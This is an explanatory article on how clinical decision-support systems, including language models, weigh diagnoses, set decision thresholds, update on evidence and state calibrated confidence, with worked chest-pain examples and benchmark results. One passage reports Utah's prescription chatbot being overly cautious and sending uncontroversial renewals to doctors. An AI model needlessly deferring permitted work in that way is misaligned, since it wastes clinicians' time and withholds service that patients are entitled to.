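# How AI decision-support systems handle uncertainty, missing data and advice to be cautious

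## What a decision-support system does and the terms used to describe it

A decision-support system is software that gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to check prescriptions, estimate risks and suggest diagnoses. Courts use related software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and armed forces use it to assess possible targets. Most of the measured evidence comes from medicine. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual description, in which the software matches one patient's characteristics to a computerized store of medical knowledge and presents the result "to the clinician for a decision". The paper traces the first such programs to the 1970s.

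The person who receives the output is often an expert whom others hold responsible for what follows. Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020) argue in *What does it mean to provide decision support* that software that hands down conclusions can intrude on the expertise it is meant to support. Early diagnostic programs such as INTERNIST-1 prompted the doctor for symptoms and returned suggested diagnoses. Researchers nicknamed this design the "Greek Oracle" and began to turn away from it in the late 1980s, though it partly came back after 2000. For everyday consultations, Richard and colleagues prefer a form of decision support that makes no recommendation and instead supplies the patient data a doctor needs, when the doctor needs it.

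### Advising and acting alone

Some medical software acts by itself rather than only advising. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* gives two examples from radiology. One tool shows a radiologist the probability that an X-ray is abnormal. The other picks out the normal X-rays and writes the reports on them without a radiologist; the European Union has approved one such product, ChestLink. The two tools could well use the same statistical model.

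Product labels do not always match this distinction. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains the categories that the American Medical Association added to its billing codes. Software is "assistive" if it detects something a doctor might miss, "augmentative" if it analyses or measures the data, and "autonomous" if it interprets the data and draws a conclusion with no doctor involved at that step. But the autonomous category has several levels. At the lowest, the software offers options and a doctor still has to act on them, which is decision support by the definition above. At the highest, the software starts treatment unless a doctor intervenes.

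A product can also move from decision support to acting alone. In January 2026 Utah announced a programme in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in such decisions. The chatbot asks about the patient's prescriptions and medical history, then either renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to drop that review soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The chatbot is close to decision support while doctors review its renewals, but without that review it would act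 alone in the cases it doesn't transfer and defer to a doctor in the rest.

It also matters whether the reviewer actually reviews the recommendation, because a doctor who signs everything unread is deciding in name only. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes one test in United States device law that depends on whether the software lets a professional examine the basis of a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

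### What goes in and what comes out

In this example, a person sees a family doctor about chest pain. There are three possible explanations, or hypotheses: a heart attack, acid reflux (stomach acid rising into the gullet) and a strained muscle in the chest wall. The doctor has to decide whether to refer the patient to hospital. The patient and all the figures in the example are invented. Exactly one of the three explanations is true, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A real doctor would start in much the same way but with a longer list. Mandell, in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, describes doctors listing the main possibilities from the complaint and basic facts such as age, then accepting or rejecting them by testing.

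A **rule-based score** applies rules that people wrote in advance, in the form "if this finding, then that output". For the chest-pain patient, it might add one point each for age over 65, pain that spreads to the arm and an abnormal heart tracing, and print "high risk" at two points or more. A doctor can check the sum by hand, but the score misses anything outside the fields its designers chose. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital alert meant to ensure that patients without a spleen were vaccinated. The alert relied on the "problem list" in the patient's record, but 71% of patients whose records mentioned spleen removal had no entry for it on that list.

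Developers build a **statistical predictor** by giving an algorithm a large set of past cases with their outcomes, rather than by writing rules. The algorithm fits a function that maps the case data to the outcomes. The input may be a table of measurements, a heart tracing or an image. The output is typically a category or a number, such as "probability of heart attack: 10%". The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 10 in every 100 patients given this figure turn out to have a heart attack. Sutton and colleagues note that users can find it hard to follow the logic behind such an output.

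A **language model** is also trained statistically, but on text, and its input and output are free text. A doctor or patient might type "tight pain since lunch, worse when I lie down", and the reply may name some diagnoses, ask a question and add a warning. The model can therefore use details that no form has a box for. But it doesn't have to collect the facts that a score would require, and "probably reflux" in the reply need not correspond to any calculated probability. Products can mix these methods. Utah's chatbot converses with the patient and also looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database.

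### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data would reduce it. The chest-pain patient either is or is not having a heart attack, but the doctor does not yet have the evidence to tell which. A heart tracing and a blood test for damage to the heart muscle would supply much of that evidence. Data can also be missing from a predictor's training set. If the set contained very few young women with heart attacks, the predictor's figure for the next young woman is unreliable, and only adding more cases like hers to the training set would fix that, not more tests on her.

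The other kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatory, comes from chance, and collecting more data does not remove it. For example, even when tests rule out a heart attack today, nobody can be sure whether the patient will have one in the next ten years, because two people with identical records can fare differently. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) make the same point about treatment in *The threshold model revisited*. They argue that nobody can know how much a drug will help or harm a particular patient, because those events lie in the future, so the decision has to rest on data from groups.

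In practice, the border between the two depends on what information can be obtained before the decision. A blood test that the family doctor cannot run until tomorrow cannot inform a decision due this afternoon. A bare "10%" on a screen looks the same in either case, although the sensible response differs. It may be worth waiting for a test that would change the figure, but if nothing would change it, the doctor has to act on 10%.

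When a system cannot give a plain answer, it can respond in several ways, and one reply can combine them all. It can state its uncertainty, as a probability or in words. It can ask for a missing fact. It can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or deferral if it also passes the case to a person. It can also advise caution, either by recommending the safer action even though the dangerous explanation is not the most likely one, or by telling the patient which signs call for a different action ("if the pain spreads to your arm, call an ambulance").

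Each of these moves has drawbacks. Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, told reporters that Doctronic had so far been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Each of those decisions takes up a doctor's time. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, worried about too little caution. The chatbot's list of drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription, and such a renewal looks routine unless someone asks about ulcers. The right amount of caution depends on how often each kind of error happens and how serious its consequences are.

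### The decision threshold

Costs enter the chest-pain case as follows. Let an unneeded hospital referral cost 1, in whatever unit one likes, and let a missed heart attack cost 19. Write *p* for the probability that the patient is having a heart attack. If the doctor refers, the referral is unneeded with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1. If the doctor sends the patient home, the expected cost is *p* × 19. Referring is the cheaper choice when

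19*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, 20*p* > 1, that is, *p* > 1/(1 + 19) = 5%.

This 5% is the decision threshold. At a probability of 4%, referring the patient has an expected loss of 0.96 and sending them home has an expected loss of 0.76, so sending them home is better. At 6%, the expected loss is 0.94 for referral and 1.14 for sending them home, so referral is better.

The approach comes from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* dates their first account of it to 1975 and describes the threshold as the probability at which a clinician is indifferent between treating and not treating when no further test is available. In the general form, which Djulbegovic and colleagues restate, the threshold is 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one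 who does not. Both are differences between two outcomes, so the 19 is how much worse a heart attack turns out when the doctor misses it than when the doctor catches it. It excludes the damage that happens either way.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the method to the common case where a test is available. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment's benefits and risks. The same reasoning underlies the value of information, which is the expected reduction in loss from learning a fact before deciding.

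The most probable hypothesis therefore need not determine the action. Suppose the doctor uses Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence) and gets 60% for reflux, 30% for a strained muscle and 10% for a heart attack. The 10% chance of a heart attack is twice the threshold for referral. The expected loss is 0.9 for referring the patient and 1.9 for sending them home, so the doctor should refer, even though reflux is the most likely diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) gives real examples of low and high thresholds. Clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly and the alternatives are less urgent. They want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

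This is also a reason to be careful with the usual way of scoring diagnostic software, which is to count how often its diagnosis matches a doctor's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Doctronic's own scientists did this with the records of 500 telehealth consultations and found a match in 80% of them. The paper had not been independently reviewed. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether the advice was safe. A system could correctly diagnose reflux in many patients and still send home the one in ten who needed a hospital.

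The formula works only if the probability is independent of the harms being weighed. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that it fails when the "disease" is the very event that the treatment should prevent, as with blood thinners for somebody who has already had one clot and may have another. The risk of a new clot would then count twice, once as the probability and once as the harm. They instead assume the underlying condition is present and calculate how high the risk of the event must be before treatment does more good than harm. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug seriously harms 1% of patients and prevents half of all clots, and both outcomes are equally bad, treatment is worthwhile once the risk of a clot exceeds 2%. They include some decisions about preventing heart attacks in this class too. The original formula still works for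 the chest-pain patient, because the question there is whether a heart attack is already happening.

Choosing the values 1 and 19 is harder. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, which can change the answer. If this patient dreads hospitals and counts an unneeded referral as 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 19), or about 14%, so a 10% chance of a heart attack is no longer enough to justify referral.

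Health professionals also disagree about the weights. Jacobs and colleagues asked groups of postgraduate students, most of them medically qualified, to list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, and to divide 100 points among them. The share given to acting wrongly is the threshold (in the chest-pain case, 1 point in 20). For switching an HIV patient to second-line drugs in a poor setting, one group of 12 arrived at 24% and another of 13 at 46%, or 42% after a second round. The threshold also depended on how the students were asked. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, dividing points gave a threshold of roughly 50%, but when students read descriptions of individual patients and decided whether to treat them, they started treatment at about 36%. These were small classroom exercises, and one HIV group met in person while the other met online, so the exact differences are weak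 evidence. Still, a system that prints "refer" or "do not refer" has some such weighting of harms built into it, even if its developers never wrote one down.

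## How systems weigh competing hypotheses

Bayes' rule is the standard against which researchers judge less formal ways of weighing hypotheses. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*, it reads

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*).

P(*H*) is the prior probability, and P(*H* | *E*) is the posterior probability. P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, which is how often the evidence occurs when the hypothesis is true. P(*E*) is how often the evidence occurs overall, calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior and adding the results.

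Suppose the chest-pain patient spent yesterday moving furniture, so a strained muscle is now the leading explanation. The doctor then learns that the patient broke into a sweat when the pain began. In this invented example, sweating accompanies 45% of heart attacks but only 20% of cases of the other two conditions.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of sweating | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
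| Heart attack | 10% | 0.45 | 0.045 | 20% |
| Reflux | 30% | 0.20 | 0.060 | 26.7% |
| Strain | 60% | 0.20 | 0.120 | 53.3% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.225 | 100% |

Strain still leads, but the probability of a heart attack has doubled to four times the 5% threshold for referral.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of a heart attack are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.45/0.20 = 2.25, meaning that sweating is 2.25 times as likely with a heart attack as without one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, which is again a probability of 20%.

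Two consequences of the rule matter for the tests described below. First, a finding that raises a probability when present must lower it when absent. Without sweating, for example, the probability of a heart attack would have dropped from 10% to about 7%. Second, the order in which findings arrive does not affect the final answer.

### Programs that calculated explicitly

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds applied Bayes' rule to patients with sudden abdominal pain. They used earlier patients' records to count how often each finding occurred with each of a short list of diagnoses, such as appendicitis or a perforated ulcer. For a new patient, a doctor recorded the findings on a form and the computer returned a probability for each diagnosis. Their paper *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1972) compared the program with doctors on 304 patients. The program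 was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 79.6%.

The program multiplied the likelihoods together as if the findings were independent once the disease was known, but many findings aren't. Suppose a nurse also notes that the chest-pain patient has clammy skin, which is the same sweat described again. A program that treats this as a second independent finding multiplies by 2.25 twice and wrongly puts the probability of a heart attack at 36%. The Leeds program also depended on local frequencies, and it was less accurate when doctors in Copenhagen tried it on their own patients. It couldn't account for a disease missing from its list either, because the probabilities of the listed diseases always added to 100%.

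MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. Its designers had few reliable frequencies to work from, so they asked specialists to attach a "certainty factor" between −1 and +1 to each of several hundred rules. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the program combined them as

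*x* + *y*(1 − *x*).

Two positive certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. Each new supporting rule removes a share of the remaining doubt, so the total never passes 1. When one factor is positive and the other negative, a later version of the method divides their sum by 1 minus the smaller absolute value, so 0.6 and −0.4 give 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

This formula also counts overlapping evidence twice, so the designers advised putting related findings into a single rule. A deeper problem is that a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes a probability, while a doctor choosing between diagnoses needs to know how probable each one now is. Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan defined a positive factor as the rise in probability divided by the largest possible rise. For the sweating patient, the heart attack's factor is (0.20 − 0.10)/0.90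 = +0.11. Strain's factor, from the corresponding formula for falling probabilities, is −0.11. The heart attack therefore ranks above strain by certainty factor, although strain is more than twice as probable.

MYCIN still performed well. In a blinded 1979 evaluation, infectious-disease experts judged 65% of its treatment recommendations for ten meningitis cases acceptable, a slightly higher share than any of the Stanford specialists in the comparison received. One likely reason is that a single antibiotic often covers several of the candidate bacteria, so MYCIN could rank them incorrectly and still recommend a suitable treatment.

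Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, deal with the overlap directly. A network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its immediate causes. The probability of any complete combination of values is the product of the matching table entries. In the chest-pain case, an arrow would run from heart attack to sweating and another from sweating to clammy skin. Once the doctor knows about the sweating, finding clammy skin as well leaves the probability of a heart attack at 20%.

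A network can also represent a patient with two diseases at once. Around 1990, researchers rebuilt the knowledge in INTERNIST-1 as a network of roughly 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. To keep it manageable, they still had to assume that diseases occur independently of each other and that findings are independent once the diseases are known. Someone also has to supply a probability for every link, and exact calculation in a large, densely connected network can take too long to be practical.

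Specialised ranking programs remain competitive in some areas. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compares seven language models with Exomiser, an established tool for genetic diseases, on 5,213 published case reports. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model. The input consisted of standardised terms for each patient's features, the format Exomiser needs, so the comparison did not test language models' main advantage, which is reading a doctor's free text.

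### How a language model produces a ranked list

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If a doctor types in a case and asks for a ranked list of diagnoses, the first name on the list is a likely continuation of that text. The model has no table of diseases and their likelihoods to consult. In an article republished by NDTV, Andrew Parsons, who teaches medicine at the University of Virginia, gives the example of "pneumonia", which in medical writing reliably follows certain patterns, such as fever together with a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray.

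These word probabilities are not probabilities of disease, partly because synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability between them. Doctors also tend to publish case reports about unusual patients, so how often a diagnosis appears in print is a poor guide to how often it occurs. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may include a Bayes calculation in those steps but are not required to.

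Developers can add Bayesian updating outside the model. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that questions the patient and applies Bayes' rule after each reply, using the current probabilities as priors and an estimate of how probable the reply would be under each candidate diagnosis. The paper argues that merely giving the model the updated case and asking for new confidence scores can produce rankings that are inconsistent from one turn to the next. Applying Bayes' rule explicitly fixes the arithmetic, but the result still depends on how good the likelihood estimates are.

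### Finding the right diagnosis

The usual test is whether the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on the model's list, and a stricter test is whether it comes first. Scores on the two can differ widely. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, which covers 392 published cases, GPT-4's list of up to ten diagnoses included the correct one in 86.7% of cases and ranked it first in 54.6%.

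Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues applied both measures to OpenAI's o1 series in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026. They gave o1-preview, an early version of the model, 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 cases that an earlier study had used to test GPT-4, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. To check whether the model had memorised published cases, the researchers compared its performance on cases from before and after its training data ended and found no significant difference.

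They also tested the full o1 model on the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced doctors each listed up to five diagnoses at three points, using only what the record contained at that point. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. At triage, when staff decide how urgently a patient needs to be seen, o1 listed the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and the two doctors in 55.3% and 50.0%. By the time of admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the doctors, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

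So o1 had its clearest lead when information was scarcest. But the doctors it beat were specialists in internal medicine, reading notes about patients they couldn't examine. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the sample was drawn from patients admitted to the hospital. The result is therefore little evidence of how well o1 can tell those patients apart from the ones who can safely go home, which is the family doctor's problem with chest pain. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write second-opinion lists and involved no real-time decisions or management of patients.

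The study also looked at "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor should consider even when they are improbable. Across 18 teaching cases, o1-preview's list included a median of 92% of them at the first stage, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. The model was better at finding diagnoses overall, but it had no clear lead on these, where a low decision threshold matters most.

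### Weighting the alternatives

A list can contain the right answer and still give a poor idea of how likely each entry is. To test the weights themselves, Brodeur and colleagues reused a set of primary-care cases that earlier researchers had given to 553 clinicians. Each case asks for the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had derived reference ranges from the medical literature. The preprint gives the median answers for four conditions, where o1-preview answered each question 100 times:

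| Condition | Reference range, before → after a positive test | o1-preview | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% → 46–65% | 70% → 95% | 80% → 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% → 3–9% | 0.3% → 2.8% | 5% → 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4.4% → 2–11% | 5% → 10.9% | 10% → 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% → 0–8.3% | 15% → 90% | 20% → 80% |

The model was mostly closer to the reference than the clinicians were, but it was badly wrong on two of the four conditions. Converting the medians to odds shows roughly where the errors lie. For pneumonia, the model's starting estimate was too high, and it also gave the test too much weight. Its medians imply that a positive test multiplies the odds by about 8, while the reference ranges imply a factor of about 2.6. For cardiac ischaemia, the model's implied factor of 2.3 agrees with the reference. GPT-4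 went from 2.5% to almost 69% on that case, which implies a factor above 80.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, judged models much less favourably than the o1 study published the same month. They tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases in stages, from the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the early findings) to the final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis. On the differential, their failure rates often exceeded 80%, counting any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

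Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the scoring. In the o1 study, a list earned a high mark if it contained the right diagnosis, whatever else was on it. Rao and colleagues counted a differential as a failure if it left out any condition in the answer key or included a wrong one, which is a harsh standard for a long list. On their measure of average accuracy, differentials scored about 21 percentage points lower than final diagnoses, a real but less dramatic gap. They also left optional reasoning settings switched off. Their results are good evidence that models do worse on early lists than on final diagnoses, but only weak evidence that they get four in five of those lists seriously wrong.

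Sometimes the evidence in a patient's record doesn't settle which hypothesis is right, and a system should recognise this. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so, using hospital notes of which about half lacked enough evidence to meet the formal criteria for the diagnosis. Four open models scored at most 0.057 out of 1 at recognising such uncertainty. After further training on notes annotated with the criteria, the same models scored between 0.594 and 0.658. On published case reports, five large commercial models, including GPT-4o and o1, averaged 0.52, while the specially trained models scored at least 0.80. These commercial models are now old, but the comparison suggests that the ability depends heavily on what developers train for, not just on model size.

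### Revising an assessment as evidence arrives

Medical schools have long used the script concordance test to examine how students judge the effect of new evidence on a diagnosis. The student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then receives one new fact and marks on a scale how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that the score reflects how closely the student's judgements agree with those of an expert panel, rather than with a single right answer. Under the usual scoring, if six of ten experts choose "slightly more likely" and three choose "no change", the first answer earns full credit and the second earns half.

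McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions and published results for ten language models in *NEJM AI* in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9% and o1-preview at 58.2%, according to the PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but scored below senior trainees and fully qualified specialists. Reasoning models chose the ends of the scale too often, and models tended to change their answer when the new fact should have made no difference.

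Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard. Scores on these tests do rise with training, with averages of 52 for students, 71 for trainees and 77 for specialists in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009). But the 553 clinicians in the probability study overestimated the effect of positive tests, some of them enormously. A model that applied Bayes' rule with correct numbers could lose marks if the panel made the same error. The models' overuse of extreme answers is harder to excuse, because clinicians gave more moderate answers even though they tend to overreact themselves.

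Another approach is to check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a puzzle about a man and a woman, one of them a doctor and the other a nurse. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the prior probability that each person was the doctor, the relevant likelihoods, and the posterior after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They then applied Bayes' rule to each model's priors and likelihoods and compared the result with its stated posterior. This can reveal an inconsistency even when the true probabilities are unknown. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) covers a wider range of problems and finds that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise probabilities within a conversation. It also concludes that models with suitable tools could already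 carry out complex updates, which supports using a tool for the calculation instead of having the model work it out in prose.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested how language models update their judgments, using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At successive points in each stay, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need one within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, adding the earlier assessment made the estimate worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. All eight models in the study became less accurate on average, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. One possible explanation is that the models count some evidence twice, because the earlier assessment rests on facts about the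 patient that are still in the current record.

Zeng and Zhang then held the current data fixed and supplied an invented previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26 points. The invented figure carried no information about the patient, so any shift was an error, but the model could not distinguish it from a genuine prior. Under Bayes' rule, a genuine prior should have a large influence, and if the new evidence were uninformative, the shift would be the full 80 points. The same problem arises when a hospital system feeds an incorrect old assessment back into a model.

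In a further experiment, the researchers changed the breathing measurements and kept the previous assessment fixed. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while matched signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of this gap could arise because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but a gap remained for moderate and strong evidence after the researchers corrected for that. A system with this bias would raise an alarm more readily than it would withdraw one. The models tested were small open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B barely beat chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator. The experiments identify errors to look for in stronger systems, but they don't show how common those errors are there.

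Under Bayes' rule, the order of findings should not affect the conclusion, but there is some evidence that it does in stronger models. Doctors call it anchoring when someone clings to a first impression, and premature closure when someone stops looking too soon. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, split 1,035 cases into pieces and gave them to models over several turns without omitting any information. Asking for the diagnosis only in the later turns improved the accuracy of the models' first firm answers by up to 62.6%. When a striking finding came early, models tended to commit to an answer based on it, and accuracy fell by up to 23.3%.

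In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still picked one of the remaining options in 55% to 81% of cases. Exam questions encourage guessing, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem, but the models also gave inappropriate answers to an average of 30% of 861 open-ended health questions. Instructions that stressed safety reduced both kinds of error but did not eliminate them.

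Premature closure can also happen when a diagnosis is correct but too general. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that models working through cancer cases consistently found the correct category of disease, but then failed to narrow it to the specific subtype when later molecular results justified doing so. Doctors need the subtype to act on the diagnosis.

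*CLIMB* (2026) examines patients who have two diseases at once. In cases designed to make both equally severe, GPT-5.6 identified the disease whose findings came first about twice as often as the other, although it was told not to stop at one diagnosis. The paper suggests that treating diagnoses as mutually exclusive could produce this pattern, because any evidence for the second then makes the first less likely. The chest-pain calculation also treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive. The probability of muscle strain fell from 60% to 53.3% only because a heart attack became more likely, but a real patient who strained a muscle moving furniture could also be having a heart attack.

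## How systems state their confidence

A system that has weighed several hypotheses may attach a figure to its answer, such as "reflux, 80%". Researchers can't judge the figure from one patient, because the diagnosis turns out to be either right or wrong. They collect many answers and compare the stated confidence with the share that were correct.

### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

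Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of answers, *p* is the confidence in an answer, and *o* is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and a system that always gives 50% gets a score of 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares groups of answers. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, use a common version with ten bins, the first for confidence up to 10%, the next for 10% to 20%, and so on. They take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, then average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

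ECE = Σ (*b*/*n*) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

where *b* is the number of answers in the bin.

Suppose a system gives ten diagnoses, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 0.10 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 (40%) | 0.20 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

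The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, and the Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40)/10 = 0.225.

If another system gave the same ten diagnoses, six of them correct, with 60% confidence in each, its ECE would be a perfect 0. But its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the first system's, because its confidence figures don't help a doctor tell the better answers from the worse ones. ECE doesn't measure that loss. It also doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) separately subtracts accuracy from average confidence. For the first system, this gives 75% − 60%, or 15 points of overconfidence.

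The two measures can also diverge on real cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compares Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were almost the same, at 0.104 and 0.109, but their ECEs were 0.25 and 0.08. Claude's higher ECE may well reflect underconfidence, since it labelled fewer of its answers high-confidence than Gemini did (88 of 200, against 128). A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 70% confidence would have an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.11.

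### Where a confidence figure comes from

One source is the **token probability**, the probability that a language model gives to the next word or word fragment (a token). On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the model's raw scores for the letters A to D and convert them into probabilities:

probability of option *k* = e^(score of *k*) / sum of e^(score) over all options

Token scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares token probabilities with the models' stated confidence on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Token probabilities had the better (lower) Brier score for every model, though only narrowly for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10).

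The method works much better for questions with fixed options than for free text, where a diagnosis can have several names. Some providers also withhold the numbers, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a **stated percentage**. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question, then showed it the question and answer again and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. This works with any model, and a doctor can read the result directly. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that the number is just more generated text. It argues that a model learns from its training data how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

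A model's internal activity seems to contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from this activity and adjusts the activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. The method made calibration four to seven times better, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

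A third source is **agreement among repeated answers**. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a doctor submits the chest-pain case ten times and gets "heart attack" four times, "myocardial infarction" three times, "reflux" twice and "muscle strain" once. The first two mean the same thing, so agreement on a heart attack is 70%.

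Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford built this grouping by meaning into a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. A language model checks which answers imply each other and puts those in one group. If *g* is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *g* × ln(*g*)

The entropy for shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 1.10 if the three diagnoses had equal shares. Counting "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different answers would raise it to 1.28 and exaggerate the doubt.

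Incompatible answers to the same question suggest that a model has no stable knowledge behind them, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains. Consistent answers don't show that the model is right, though, because a model with a firm misconception will repeat it every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement and by entropy, and found o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models overconfident on problems they often got wrong. Asking a question repeatedly also multiplies the computation needed.

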